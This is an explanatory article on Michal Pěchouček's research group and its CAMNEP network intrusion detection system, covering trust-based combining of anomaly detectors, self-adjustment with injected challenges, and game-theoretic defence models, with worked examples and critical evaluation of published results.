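# Michal Pěchouček's research on game theory and machine learning for network security

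## What problem did Pěchouček's group take on, and who worked on it?

Michal Pěchouček (born 1972) is a Czech computer scientist and the rector of the Czech Technical University in Prague. He works on artificial intelligence, particularly multi-agent systems, in which separate programs, each with its own data and task, cooperate by exchanging messages. From about 2007 his research group applied this approach to computer security and built CAMNEP, a system that searches the traffic of large networks for signs of attack. The group then used game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, to plan defences against attackers who adapt. The research also led to a company, Cognitive Security, which the network equipment maker Cisco bought in 2013.

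Pěchouček studied technical cybernetics in Prague and knowledge systems in Edinburgh, and holds a doctorate in artificial intelligence and biocybernetics from the Czech Technical University. According to his curriculum vitae (Pěchouček, 2025), he took his first academic post there in 1998 and founded his group, now the university's Artificial Intelligence Center, in 2000. He became a full professor in 2010 and has supervised 16 doctoral students. Security was one of several interests. He also led projects funded by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to the AI Center's online biography, *Michal Pěchouček*. President Petr Pavel appointed him rector in January 2026 for a four-year term (Czech Technical University in Prague, 2026).

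### Signatures, anomalies and flow records

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and notifies operators of possible attacks. Many such systems, including the widely used program Snort, compare traffic with a library of patterns, each typical of one known attack. This method, called signature matching, lets operators identify a known attack fairly precisely, but the library has no pattern for an attack that nobody has described yet.

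Anomaly detection programs build a model of the expected traffic on a particular network and flag actual traffic that differs from it, without using the library. They can therefore catch new attacks, including "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws that defenders do not yet know about. Rehák, Pěchouček and colleagues acknowledged in a short 2008 conference paper, *CAMNEP: Agent-Based Network Intrusion Detection System*, that this approach has a higher error rate.

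Pěchouček's group applied anomaly detection to flow records. Computers send data in small units called packets, and a flow is a one-way stream of packets that share source and destination addresses, ports and protocol. A port is a number that identifies a service on a computer, such as its web server. Network equipment can summarise each flow in a short record, and the group used NetFlow, Cisco's format for such records. *Runtime Monitoring and Dynamic Reconfiguration for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Rehák, Staab and colleagues, 2009) lists a record's contents as the addresses, ports and protocol, the number of packets and bytes, the duration, and some technical markers of how the connection went. The record holds no message content. The equipment typically gathers records for one to five minutes and then sends them in a batch for analysis.

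Many attacks leave a recognisable pattern in even this limited information. In a horizontal scan, one machine contacts many addresses to find out which computers are online, as malicious software often does when it spreads. In a vertical scan, it tries many ports on a single computer to learn which services run there. One of the group's own test attacks scanned 1,024 ports on one host, producing a burst of about a thousand tiny flows between the same two addresses. Password guessing produces long runs of similar connections to a login service, and a flood, or denial-of-service attack, produces a very large amount of traffic. An operator can also find infected hosts this way, because a compromised computer usually starts to scan, flood or send spam itself.

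The method also works on encrypted traffic, because flow records draw only on packet headers, which carry addresses and other delivery information. Encryption hides the content of a message but does not hide the headers the method needs.

For the same reason, an attacker who breaks into one computer with one well-crafted message leaves a record of an ordinary connection of ordinary length. In its conference paper, the group excludes stealthy attacks on single hosts from the system's purpose. In a longer journal article, *CAMNEP: An intrusion detection system for high-speed networks* (Rehák, Pěchouček and colleagues, 2008), it accepts that some small attacks will go undetected. Detection of even large attacks depends on the background traffic. According to the 2009 paper, an attack that stands out in light night-time traffic may pass unnoticed during the day on a system with identical settings.

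### Why false alarms decide whether a system is usable

Unusual traffic can be harmless. In the journal article's test, the harmless traffic that scored as suspicious included file-sharing networks, heavy web use and servers with irregular activity. A detector produces a false positive when it flags legitimate traffic as an attack, and a false negative when it treats an attack as normal. Tuning the detector to reduce one usually increases the other.

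An operator should not tolerate many false positives, even though a missed attack does more harm than a wasted check, because false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 flows are malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. It raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones (1% of the remaining 99,900 flows), so only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms are right.

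In general, if p is the share of flows that are malicious, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f the share of legitimate flows that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When attacks are rare, p is tiny and the result depends mostly on f. A perfect detection rate would barely help in the example, because with 100 correct alarms and 999 false ones, still only about 9% of alarms would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms correct.

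Psychologists and statisticians call the mistake of ignoring p the base-rate fallacy, and the journal article cites a 2000 paper by Axelsson that applied it to intrusion detection. Rehák and colleagues concluded that most anomaly detection methods of the time were scientifically respectable but unfit for commercial use, because few organisations could afford the staff to check the output. *Don't Bury Your Head in Warnings*, a paper on how to distribute alerts among security analysts, starts from the observation that networks produce far more alerts than analysts can investigate. The group therefore aimed for fewer false positives with the same false negatives, as Rehák, Bartoš and colleagues put it in a Czech presentation, *Monitoring sítí pomocí NetFlow dat*.

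### Several detectors instead of one

The group used existing detection methods instead of inventing a new one. It placed each method in a separate program, an "agent", which assesses every flow and exchanges assessments with the other agents. This design drew on Pěchouček's background in multi-agent systems. Researchers in that field had already developed trust models, which an agent uses to estimate from experience how far it can rely on another. CAMNEP uses such a model to score network traffic.

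Combining detectors can greatly reduce false alarms if they make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors have the error rates of the example above, and the system raises an alarm only when both flag the same flow. If their errors were completely independent, the pair would still catch 98 of the 100 attacks but would wrongly flag only about 10 legitimate flows, so roughly nine alarms in ten would be correct. Real detectors will do worse because they process the same traffic, and a harmless server with unusual traffic may well trigger both.

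The available methods seem to have differed enough to be worth combining. In *GAMNEP Game-theoretic approach to network intrusion detection*, a set of slides on a later project, Pěchouček, Bartoš and colleagues gave six of them star ratings. One method earned five stars for detecting scans and two for floods, while another earned five for floods and only one for horizontal scans. These are the group's own ratings. According to the 2009 paper, a combination still cannot reliably separate an attack from normal traffic if none of its methods can.

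### The attacker as an opponent

An attacker may learn how a network's defence works and change tactics. In *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games* (2016), Durkota, Lisý and colleagues argue that many security tools ignore this, and that a measure that works at first can lose its effect as attackers adapt. Game theory lets defenders account for this reaction in advance. In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions.

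Suppose a network has two entrances and the defender can watch only one at a time. Entrance A leads to data worth 3 units, and entrance B to data worth 1. The attacker picks one entrance and takes the data behind it if it is unwatched, but otherwise gets nothing. The game is zero-sum because the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. The table shows the attacker's gain.

| | Attacker tries A | Attacker tries B |
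|---|---|---|
| Defender watches A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender watches B | 3 | 0 |

If the defender always watches A, an attacker who notices will attack B and gain 1 every time. Always watching B is worse, because the attacker can then gain 3 from A. The defender does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. If the defender watches A three quarters of the time, an attack on A succeeds in a quarter of cases and yields 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 on average. An attack on B succeeds in three quarters of cases and also yields 1 × 3/4 = 0.75. The attacker can expect no more than 0.75, even with full knowledge of the probabilities, as long as the outcome of each random draw stays secret.

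Against this kind of defence, the attacker also does best by mixing, choosing A a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time. The defender then loses 0.75 on average whichever entrance they watch. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. The attacker usually goes for the less valuable data because the defender usually guards the more valuable data.

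Lisý, Píbil and colleagues (2012), in *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition*, considered it natural to model network security as a zero-sum game, since the plans a defender most needs to detect are the ones an attacker most wants to hide. The fit is not exact, because stolen records may be worth little to a thief and a great deal to their owner, and money a defender spends on monitoring does not go to the attacker. Lisý and colleagues argued that the solution is still useful in such cases because it guarantees a certain level of performance against any opponent, though possibly not the best level available. That seems right, but the guarantee holds only if the model has the actions and losses roughly correct.

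### The group, its partners and its funders

Martin Rehák, a researcher in Pěchouček's group with an engineering degree from the École Centrale Paris, led the detection work and is the first author of its main papers. Martin Grill, Jan Stiborek and Karel Bartoš worked with him on the system. Tomáš Pevný contributed expertise in machine learning. Viliam Lisý and Branislav Bošanský, who both earned their doctorates at the Czech Technical University, developed the game theory.

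The traffic data came from Masaryk University in Brno, where Pavel Čeleda, Jiří Novotný, Vojtěch Krmíček and others worked on the probes, devices that record flows without interfering with the traffic. Their hardware could handle a link of one gigabit per second in both directions, which mattered because CAMNEP was meant to run on the busy main links of large networks. Eugen Staab, Volker Fusenig and Thomas Engel of the University of Luxembourg joined the 2009 work on how the system could test and adjust itself.

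Two partners in the United States specialised in security games, which model how a defender should deploy limited resources against an intelligent opponent. Christopher Kiekintveld of the University of Texas at El Paso worked with the group on honeypots, decoy computers that attract and expose attackers, beginning with *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Allocation in Computer Networks* (Píbil, Lisý and colleagues, 2012). He also co-wrote *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for solving large games. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California contributed to *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks* (Vaněk, Yin and colleagues, 2012), a study of which packets a defender should inspect. Pěchouček had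 spent three months at Tambe's university as a Fulbright scholar in 2011.

Pěchouček's own contribution is harder to identify. He is usually the second or last author, and the documents mostly show him as organiser and supervisor. The GAMNEP slides name him as principal investigator of a team of thirteen. Masaryk University's *Reflective-Cognitive Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the record of CAMNEP's second phase, lists him as the person responsible on the Prague side. In his doctoral thesis on honeypot games, Durkota (2018) thanks Pěchouček as supervisor and Lisý as "supervisor specialist", which suggests that Lisý gave at least some of the detailed guidance. CAMNEP's central trust model comes from a 2007 paper by Rehák and Pěchouček alone, which is the clearest sign that Pěchouček also contributed more directly to the technical work.

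Much of the money came from the American military. The US Army funded CAMNEP through one contract in 2007 and another from June 2008 to December 2009, and the Czech Ministry of Education also supported it. In the 2012 paper on game theory, Lisý and colleagues thank the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the international branch of the US Navy's research office, and the Czech Science Foundation. Durkota's thesis also lists the Czech Ministry of the Interior and the Technology Agency of the Czech Republic as funders. Cisco, which by then owned Cognitive Security, helped pay for the honeypot research that Durkota and colleagues published in 2016.

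## How did CAMNEP detect attacks and adjust itself?

CAMNEP processed flow records in batches, each covering five minutes in the group's main tests. It gave every flow a trustfulness score from 0 (fully distrusted) to 1 (fully trusted). In the 2008 version, four programs called detection agents produced the scores. Each agent rated how unusual the flows were, used all the agents' ratings to update its own record of which kinds of traffic to trust, and then scored the flows from that record. CAMNEP averaged the four scores, and the operator looked at the least trusted traffic. In 2009 the group added a mechanism that chose the averaging rule automatically by testing the system on recordings of known attacks.

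### Four measures of unusual traffic

Each detection agent ran its own version of a published method. For each flow, MINDS, the Minnesota Intrusion Detection System, counts how many flows in the batch share that flow's source, its destination, or certain combinations of address and port. It then compares the counts with past traffic.

The method of Xu and colleagues takes all the flows from one source and calculates the entropy of their source ports, destination ports and destination addresses. Entropy measures how widely values are spread. If a computer sends 1,024 flows, the entropy of their destination addresses can range from zero, when they all go to one address, to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, when each goes to a different address. A horizontal scan typically targets one port on many addresses, while a vertical scan targets many ports on one address. Fixed rules then separate suspicious combinations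 of entropy values from normal ones.

The other two methods come from Lakhina and colleagues. Both use principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds how several measurements usually vary together. One agent applied it to the volume of traffic from each source, and the other to the three entropies that Xu's method uses. The anomaly is the part of the current measurements that does not fit the usual patterns.

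### How the trust model dilutes false alarms

Each agent rated the anomaly of every flow between 0 and 1 and sent the ratings to the other agents. Because each flow happens only once, the agent kept a record of groups of similar flows rather than single flows. It described a flow by its identity (addresses, ports, protocol, bytes and packets) and by its context, meaning the measurements that the agent's own detection method used. These features placed the flow at a point in an abstract space, where similar flows lay close together.

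The agent kept a set of representative points, called centroids, in this space and stored a trustfulness value for each. The anomaly ratings of a new flow changed the trustfulness of nearby centroids, affecting the closest ones most. The agent then calculated the flow's trustfulness from that of the centroids around it.

All the agents received the same ratings, but they grouped the flows differently because each used a different context. Suppose MINDS wrongly flags 50 flows from a busy web server. In another agent's space, those flows may lie among ordinary traffic. If a centroid there represents 950 ordinary flows with an anomaly of 0.1 and the 50 flagged flows with an anomaly of 0.9, the average anomaly is only 0.14. If we ignore distances and past traffic, the trustfulness is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86, and the false alarm disappears. But the thousand flows of a port scan resemble one another on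 most measures, so they gather around one centroid in each agent's model. Little normal traffic dilutes them, so their trustfulness stays low in the final average.

In their journal article, Rehák and colleagues show this effect in a test with a scan of 1,024 ports. The MINDS agent gave some harmless traffic a trustfulness of about 0.3, lower than its score for the scan. But the scan was the only event that all three agents in the test scored below 0.5, and in the combined scores it formed a separate peak at about 0.4.

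The centroids also carried over from one batch to the next, so a record of normal behaviour could outweigh a brief anomaly. However, the model also dilutes attack traffic that does not cluster together. Grill's doctoral thesis, *Combining Network Anomaly Detectors* (2016), measured this effect with a later version of the smoothing. It used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious flow looks more anomalous than a randomly chosen legitimate one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Smoothing raised the AUC for requests in a horizontal scan from 0.82 to 0.83. It lowered the AUC for replies from 0.77 to 0.66, because each scanned computer sends perhaps one reply, which is lost among its normal traffic. This does little harm, since the requests already identify the attacker.

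### What the 2008 tests found

For the 2008 conference paper, Rehák and colleagues ran a mix of scans, password guessing and other attacks. CAMNEP consistently detected attacks of more than 400 flows in five minutes, or about 1% of all flows. An attack counted as detected if its trustfulness was below 0.2, or more than one standard deviation below the average for all traffic. (The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average.) If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of all flows would meet the second condition, so a lot of harmless traffic might fall in the same suspicious range as a "detected" attack.

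The group also compared CAMNEP with an experienced administrator on 30 minutes of real traffic. The administrator took more than a day to analyze it, and CAMNEP's results were slightly better. About half of the incidents each reported were false, from a total of 17. That is a good result for a system that works in near-real time, although 17 incidents are too few to establish such a small difference.

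On this traffic, CAMNEP had about half as many false positives as a plain average of the anomaly ratings and found more real attacks, so the trust model contributed something beyond averaging. The paper also reports that CAMNEP had about a tenth as many false positives and missed attacks as any single method, counted by traffic source.

### Testing the system while it runs

The 2008 version gave every agent the same weight. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody knows which agent is most accurate, but the best weights depend on the traffic and change during the day. In 2009, Rehák and colleagues therefore added 30 aggregation agents, each with its own averaging rule. Some rules gave fixed weights to particular detection methods. Others weighted the scores by rank, for example by averaging only the three lowest. The system now had five detection agents, including one based on TAPS, a method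 for finding scans.

To choose among the rules, CAMNEP mixed challenges into the live traffic. A challenge is a set of flow records from a past incident of known type. Malicious challenges were recorded attacks, and legitimate ones were harmless events that detectors tend to flag by mistake. The detection and aggregation agents could not tell challenges from live flows. After scoring, the system removed the challenges from the operator's results and compared each rule's scores for them with the known answers.

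For each type of attack, the score of an aggregation agent in one batch is

t = (ȳ − x̄) / (σ_y + σ_x),

where ȳ and x̄ are the mean trustfulness of the legitimate and malicious challenges, and σ_y and σ_x are their standard deviations. Suppose one rule gives legitimate challenges a mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and malicious ones a mean of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its score is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. Another rule separates the means by 0.6, but both its standard deviations are 0.2, so it scores only 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The first rule is better because its results overlap less.

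The group assumed the scores follow bell curves, which makes t easy to interpret. With the first rule, a threshold of 0.6 is two standard deviations from both means, so about 2.3% of challenges of each kind fall on the wrong side. For the second rule, the equivalent figure is about 6.7%.

CAMNEP took a weighted average of t over the last five batches, with weights of about 46%, 26%, 15%, 8% and 5% from newest to oldest. It then combined the results for all attack types into one trust score for each aggregation agent, and the agent with the highest score classified the live traffic.

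Too many challenges would distort the detectors' picture of normal traffic, so CAMNEP tried to use as few as it could. To estimate a mean to within a margin m, it needs about

n = (zσ / m)²

challenges, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and a margin of 0.05, that is 35 challenges. The system set the margin just small enough to tell the two best rules apart, with a lower limit so that two nearly equal rules would not require a huge number. In the experiment, the total peaked at about 100 challenges per batch and settled at around 40.

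### Weighting the attacks by damage

An operator may care more about a stolen server than about unauthorised file sharing. CAMNEP represented these priorities with attack trees, diagrams that show which combinations of steps lead to an attacker's goal. The operator estimated the damage from each goal, and the system used these estimates to set the mix of challenges.

In the paper's example, a server takeover causes damage of 900 and file sharing causes damage of 100. An attacker can take over the server by two routes, both of which begin with a horizontal scan. In the first, the attacker identifies the server's software ("fingerprinting") and then exploits it with a buffer overflow, sending a program more data than it has room for. In the second, the attacker guesses a password for SSH, a remote login service. The guessing requests and the server's responses are separate steps in the tree,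 so each route has three steps.

Each route to a goal gets an equal share of the weight, which is split equally among the route's steps. The scan is one of three steps on each of the two takeover routes, so its weight within the tree is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3. The takeover accounts for 90% of the total damage, so the scan gets 0.9 × 1/3 = 30% of the malicious challenges.

| Type of attack | Weight within its tree | Share of malicious challenges |
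|---|---|---|
| Horizontal scan | 1/3 | 30% |
| Fingerprinting | 1/6 | 15% |
| Buffer overflow | 1/6 | 15% |
| SSH password guessing | 1/3 | 30% |
| File sharing | 1 | 10% |

The same percentages weight the attack types in the agent trust score. The method is easy to apply, but it treats all routes to a goal as equally likely, regardless of difficulty, and it depends on the operator's damage estimates.

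### What the 2009 tests found

The group tested the self-adjustment on about 70 five-minute intervals of university traffic, weighting all attack types equally. The table shows the average number of errors per interval, counted by traffic source, so a computer that sends a thousand suspicious flows counts once.

| Averaging rule | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the detection agents | 14.7 | 12.5 |
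| Fixed rule with the fewest false negatives | 9.8 | 125.2 |
| Best fixed rule overall | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| Rule chosen by challenges | 14.0 | 3.1 |

The self-adjusting system had 75% fewer false positives than the plain average and missed slightly fewer attackers. It also had fewer false positives than the best fixed rule, which the group could identify only afterwards. It could do this because the best rule changed over time and the system adjusted to the change. The system needed time to learn, and false positives jumped at around the twentieth interval, before it had reliable estimates of the rules' performance.

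The self-adjustment hardly changed the number of missed attackers. The rule that missed the fewest attackers produced about 40 times as many false positives as the self-adjusting system, so few operators would want to use that rule. *Adaptive Multiagent System for Network Traffic Monitoring* (Rehák, Pěchouček and colleagues, 2009) described CAMNEP's error rate as acceptable. Its 3.1 false positives per interval would add up to almost 900 a day, though many would probably involve the same computers.

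In a second experiment, the group tuned CAMNEP to the server takeover and then attacked one of its own computers with standard security tools. Scans and fingerprinting became easier to detect. Password guessing, which had been undetectable with the basic settings, became detectable. Buffer overflows remained undetectable with every rule because they involve so little traffic. The group had listed a buffer overflow among the attacks CAMNEP found in the 2008 sample, but the short paper does not describe it, so it is unclear why CAMNEP could detect that one.

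In traffic that did not contain the takeover attack, tuning lowered the share of alerts that were correct from 42% to 39%. Over 72 intervals, false alerts rose from 201 to 249, while correct alerts rose from 146 to 161 and missed attacks fell from 39 to 37. According to the paper, most of the false alerts were repetitive, so fewer than 20 filtering rules could remove about 80% of them. The group reports no test of such rules on later traffic.

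These results come from a single university network, and the researchers labelled the traffic themselves. They put the malicious share at roughly 10% in one place and at about 20,000 of 80,000 flows, or 25%, in another. Both shares are high, and the base-rate problem would be worse on a network with fewer attacks.

### Can an attacker mislead the self-adjustment?

An attacker can influence a system that learns from live traffic. Someone planning to guess passwords could first send fabricated flows that make recorded password attacks harder to distinguish from background traffic. The rule that best detects password guessing would then score badly on the challenges, and CAMNEP might switch to a less sensitive rule just before the real attack.

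Rehák and colleagues defended CAMNEP by having it select its challenges at random, using a number generator whose output an attacker would not know. The attacker therefore could not easily predict which rule would be in use and would have to evade several. As a second defence, the system stopped using old results, so fabricated traffic no longer affected the scores after five batches, or 25 minutes.

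Both defences seem useful but limited. About half of the selections in the experiment went to two of the 30 rules, and those two gave half their weight to the same three detection methods. An attacker who could evade these methods would have a fair chance of avoiding detection. Forgetting reduces the effect of old manipulation but increases the effect of recent manipulation, since the newest batch carries 46% of the weight. The group did not test either defence against an attacker trying to mislead the system. Rehák, Pěchouček and colleagues later used game theory to make the adjustment more robust against such attacks.

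### The 2014 botnet comparison

*An empirical comparison of botnet detection methods* (García, Grill and colleagues, 2014) put CAMNEP through a harder test, and it performed poorly. A botnet is a group of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. Pěchouček was not an author, but two of the four authors, Martin Grill and Jan Stiborek, had helped to build CAMNEP, so the poor results are unlikely to reflect hostility to the system.

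The team infected virtual Windows XP computers with real malware and connected them to the Czech Technical University's network. The 13 traffic recordings, made in 2011, are now a public dataset called CTU-13, which Stratosphere IPS describes as a mix of botnet, normal and background traffic. The team used five recordings for the final test. By then CAMNEP had eight types of detector, and it trained on the first 25 minutes of each recording. The team compared it with BClus, another of the team's own methods, which learns from labelled examples of botnet traffic, and BotHunter, an outside program that looks for the typical stages of an infection.

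The comparison counted computers instead of flows and gave extra credit for early detection. Its main measure was the F-measure, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of infected computers that the method detects. The F-measure ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both shares are high.

| Recording | CAMNEP | BClus | BotHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one computer sending spam | below 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
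| 2: the same botnet, shorter recording | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 6: scanning of mail servers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 8: scanning and password cracking | 0.08 | 0.14 | no detections |
| 9: ten computers sending spam | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

By the paper's weighted figures, CAMNEP wrongly flagged under 0.5% of normal computers in every recording, but it missed nearly all the infected ones. Even in the ninth recording, it found only about 9% of them. BClus found more, but its false positive rate was 20% to 40% in four of the five recordings, which would make it unusable on most networks.

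In these tests, the F-measure favored detectors that raised alarms readily. At least 90% of the flows in each test recording were background traffic of unknown type, which the team left out of the scoring. A method that labeled every computer infected would have scored between 0.65 and 0.73, higher than all three real systems. CAMNEP raised alarms sparingly, which would be more useful on a real network, where harmless computers vastly outnumber infected ones.

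The results for CAMNEP's individual detectors are more troubling because they bear on its central idea. One detector looked for unusual combinations of TCP flags, the markers in a flow record that show how a connection opened and closed. One version of it beat the combined system in all five recordings. In recording 6, it scored 0.86, against 0.04 for CAMNEP as a whole. It also raised more false alarms, flagging between 1% and 5% of normal computers. Still, the gap suggests that CAMNEP discarded good evidence, since its trust model removes anomalies that only one method reports, including some that are real attacks.

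Grill's thesis shows that combining detectors could still help detect the same kind of malicious software. He tested a later CAMNEP with 16 detectors on traffic from Neris, the botnet in recordings 1, 2 and 9. The average single detector had an AUC of 0.56, hardly better than chance. Combining the detectors raised this to 0.69, and smoothing and a final round of averaging raised it to 0.87. The AUC measures only how well a system ranks flows, and even at 0.87, a legitimate flow would look more suspicious than a Neris flow about 13% of the time.

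## What did game theory add against an attacker who adapts?

Pěchouček's group used game theory to choose CAMNEP's settings, to infer what an attacker was planning, and to decide where to place defences such as honeypots. In most of these models, the attacker knows the defence and chooses the best response to it.

### Choosing the detector's settings

CAMNEP's 2009 trust score combined the results for all attack types, so the winning averaging rule could still be weak against one of them. An informed attacker would choose that type. In *Game Theoretical Adaptation Model for Intrusion Detection System* (2011), Rehák, Pěchouček and colleagues modelled this problem as a new game in each time interval. The defender picks a system configuration, and the attacker simultaneously picks a type of attack, such as a scan or password guessing.

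The payoffs depend mainly on how likely each configuration is to detect each attack and on its rate of false alarms. CAMNEP estimated both from its responses to challenges. The game is not zero-sum, because the administrators the group consulted thought it unrealistic to equate the attacker's gain with the defender's loss.

The system can look for a Nash equilibrium, which requires an estimate of the attacker's payoffs. It can also use the max-min rule, which selects the option with the best worst case and needs no such estimate. Suppose one configuration detects 98% of scans and 50% of password attacks, while another detects 75% and 65%. If false alarms and damage are equal, the first has the better average (74% against 70%), but max-min selects the second because an attacker who knows the system would guess passwords.

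Payoffs based on attacks in live traffic would also stay up to date, but an attacker could then steer the system with decoy attacks. With challenges, the defender chooses the attacks, although an attacker can still alter the surrounding traffic, as in the 2009 version.

Rehák and colleagues reported that the game-based version did at least as well as direct optimisation, both on challenges and on real attacks against the monitored network. They favoured max-min, which gave consistent results and was trivial to compute. However, they give no figures in their two-page paper, and they assert the extra protection against a well-informed attacker without measuring it.

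*Game Theoretical Model for Adaptive Intrusion Detection System* (2014), by Jan Stiborek and others but not Pěchouček, expanded the model. In experiments for his doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Stiborek found that the game outperformed the earlier trust-based selection. Because a fixed library of challenges goes out of date as malware changes, he proposed simulating legitimate traffic and recording new malicious traffic by running malware in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

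### Working out the attacker's plan

The adaptation game treats each interval separately, but many intrusions take several steps. Lisý and colleagues therefore modelled the whole sequence. The attacker follows a plan, one action at a time, and the defender chooses a detector setting at each step. Neither sees the other's choices, but the defender receives a report of each action, which may be wrong, and knows how often each setting misreports one action as another.

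The attacker's payoff is

u = g / (1 + c),

where g is the value of the plan if it goes unobserved and c is the number of steps that the defender correctly identifies. The defender loses the same amount. A plan worth 86 yields 86 if the defender identifies no steps, 43 after one and about 28.7 after two.

An attacker may therefore prefer a less valuable plan that is harder to identify. For example, if identification halves an attack's value, a noisy one-step attack worth 90 that the defender identifies 90% of the time has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 45 = 49.5. A quiet attack worth 70 that the defender identifies 30% of the time has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 35 = 59.5.

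Under the formula, the defender cannot stop an attack halfway, so a five-step plan worth 86 still yields the attacker 14.3 after the defender has identified every step. The formula also has no penalty for false alarms, which is a serious omission.

### Searching two trees

A game tree branches at every choice or chance event. If the attacker has five actions, the defender has five settings and there are five possible reports, each step has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 outcomes. Ten steps give 125¹⁰ possible sequences, or almost 10²¹, which is far too many to search.

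Lisý and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each player a separate tree that contains only what that player can know. The attacker sees only their own actions, so the attacker's tree has 5¹⁰ branches, or about 10 million. The defender knows the settings and the reports, so the defender's tree has 25¹⁰ branches, or about 10¹⁴. That is still too many to search completely, so they sampled the trees with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which plays a game many times and concentrates on promising moves.

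The program starts each simulated game by following a path through the attacker's tree. It then follows the defender's tree, drawing a random report at each step according to the attacker's action and the chosen setting. At the end, it calculates the payoff and updates the statistics for the chosen moves in both trees. Moves that have done well become more likely in later games, but the program still selects the others sometimes. In most cases it ran more than 10 million games for each step of the attack.

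During a real attack, the program keeps a list of the most likely positions in the attacker's tree. After each report, it multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action would produce that report, then rescales the results to sum to one. This combines its observations with what a rational attacker would probably do.

In 2012 Lisý and colleagues had not fully proved that this search reaches a Nash equilibrium. They relied on a proof for games with a single simultaneous move and on encouraging experiments. In 2014 Bošanský and colleagues published a double-oracle algorithm that computes exact equilibria for zero-sum games with several moves and hidden information. It is a proven alternative when the game is small enough, but it does not show that the 2012 search converges.

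### What if the attacker is not rational?

Lisý and colleagues illustrated their approach with three plans, A, B and C, worth 9, 9 and 7 to the attacker. Based on the observations alone, the plans have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. One earlier method selects C because it is the most probable. Another multiplies the probabilities by the values to get 1.8, 2.7 and 3.5, and also selects C. But a rational attacker would never choose C when the other plans are worth more. Lisý and colleagues therefore exclude C, treat A and B as equally likely before the observations, and select B because it fits the observations better.

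However, two plans of equal value are not necessarily equally likely. In the earlier game with two entrances, both were equally profitable in equilibrium, but the attacker tried one three times as often as the other. If attackers chose A 70% of the time and B 30%, the weights would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for A and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for B, so A would be the better guess. The mistake affects only the example, because the algorithm estimates how often an attacker would choose each plan.

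Excluding C is riskier. Suppose attackers choose C a quarter of the time, by mistake or because they value the plans differently, and otherwise choose A and B equally often. C then becomes the best guess, with a weight of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, compared with 0.375 × 0.3 = 0.1125 for B.

### Tests of plan recognition

The simulated network allowed 12 attack actions, which could be combined into over 150,000 plans. The detector had three settings, one each for actions that produce high, medium or low traffic. The group selected five plans that the search rated as likely and simulated each 200 times. The program ranked the true plan first in 38.6% of runs, and the true plan's median rank was fifth. The attacker's payoff was significantly lower than with random or fixed detector settings, and only slightly higher than with the best settings in hindsight.

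The task was easier than the number of possible plans suggests, because a program that always named the same one of the five test plans would have been right in 20% of runs. The plans also came from the algorithm under test, so the simulated attackers behaved roughly as the model assumed. Results were worst for the fifth plan, which the search had chosen in just over 1% of its samples. One would expect this if the method works less well against less rational attackers.

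The project slides by Pěchouček and colleagues describe a second test, which used recorded traffic with one real and ten simulated attacks. The defender chose among 22 classifiers in five-minute stages. The table shows the attacker's average payoff, so lower values are better for the defender.

| How the defender chose the classifier | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|
| Best choice in hindsight | 36.17 |
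| Game-based choice | 38.68 |
| Random choice | 41.48 |
| Original CAMNEP | 41.99 |
| Worst choice in hindsight | 47.88 |

The game-based method achieved about half of the possible improvement over random choice. The original CAMNEP did no better than random choice, though it had not been designed to minimise this payoff. The result is encouraging but weak, because it rests on only eleven attacks and has no error margins. The team also marked the stages that contained attack steps, which probably made the task easier than live detection.

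The slides list several "realistic" assumptions, including that both players are rational and know every possible plan, and that the quality of the classifiers does not change. The last assumption conflicts with the group's 2009 finding that the best averaging rule changes over time. It is also hard to list every plan, since an attacker may use a method that nobody has described.

### Where to inspect packets

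Defenders can also use game theory before an attack to decide where to use limited resources. Deep packet inspection examines packets' contents but delays traffic, so a network can inspect only some packets. In the game by Vaněk and colleagues, the attacker controls several source computers and chooses a target for each. The defender chooses what fraction of traffic to inspect at each point, such as a firewall, within a total budget. In this Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy first, and the attacker responds with full knowledge of it.

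The defender loses a target's value if at least one malicious packet reaches it. The attacker gains that value but incurs a penalty for each source that the defender detects. If a malicious packet passes two points that inspect 50% and 10% of traffic, it escapes detection with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. This assumes that inspection always recognises a malicious packet.

In the paper's example, the targets are worth 6 and 2, the penalty is 1, and the defender can inspect 6 units of traffic. In the published solution, the defender inspects 85.7% of the 3 units on the route to the more valuable target and 68.6% of the 5 units on the other route. An attack on the more valuable target then earns the attacker an average of 6 × 0.143 − 0.857 = 0.001, which makes it barely worth trying, and the defender loses 0.858 on average.

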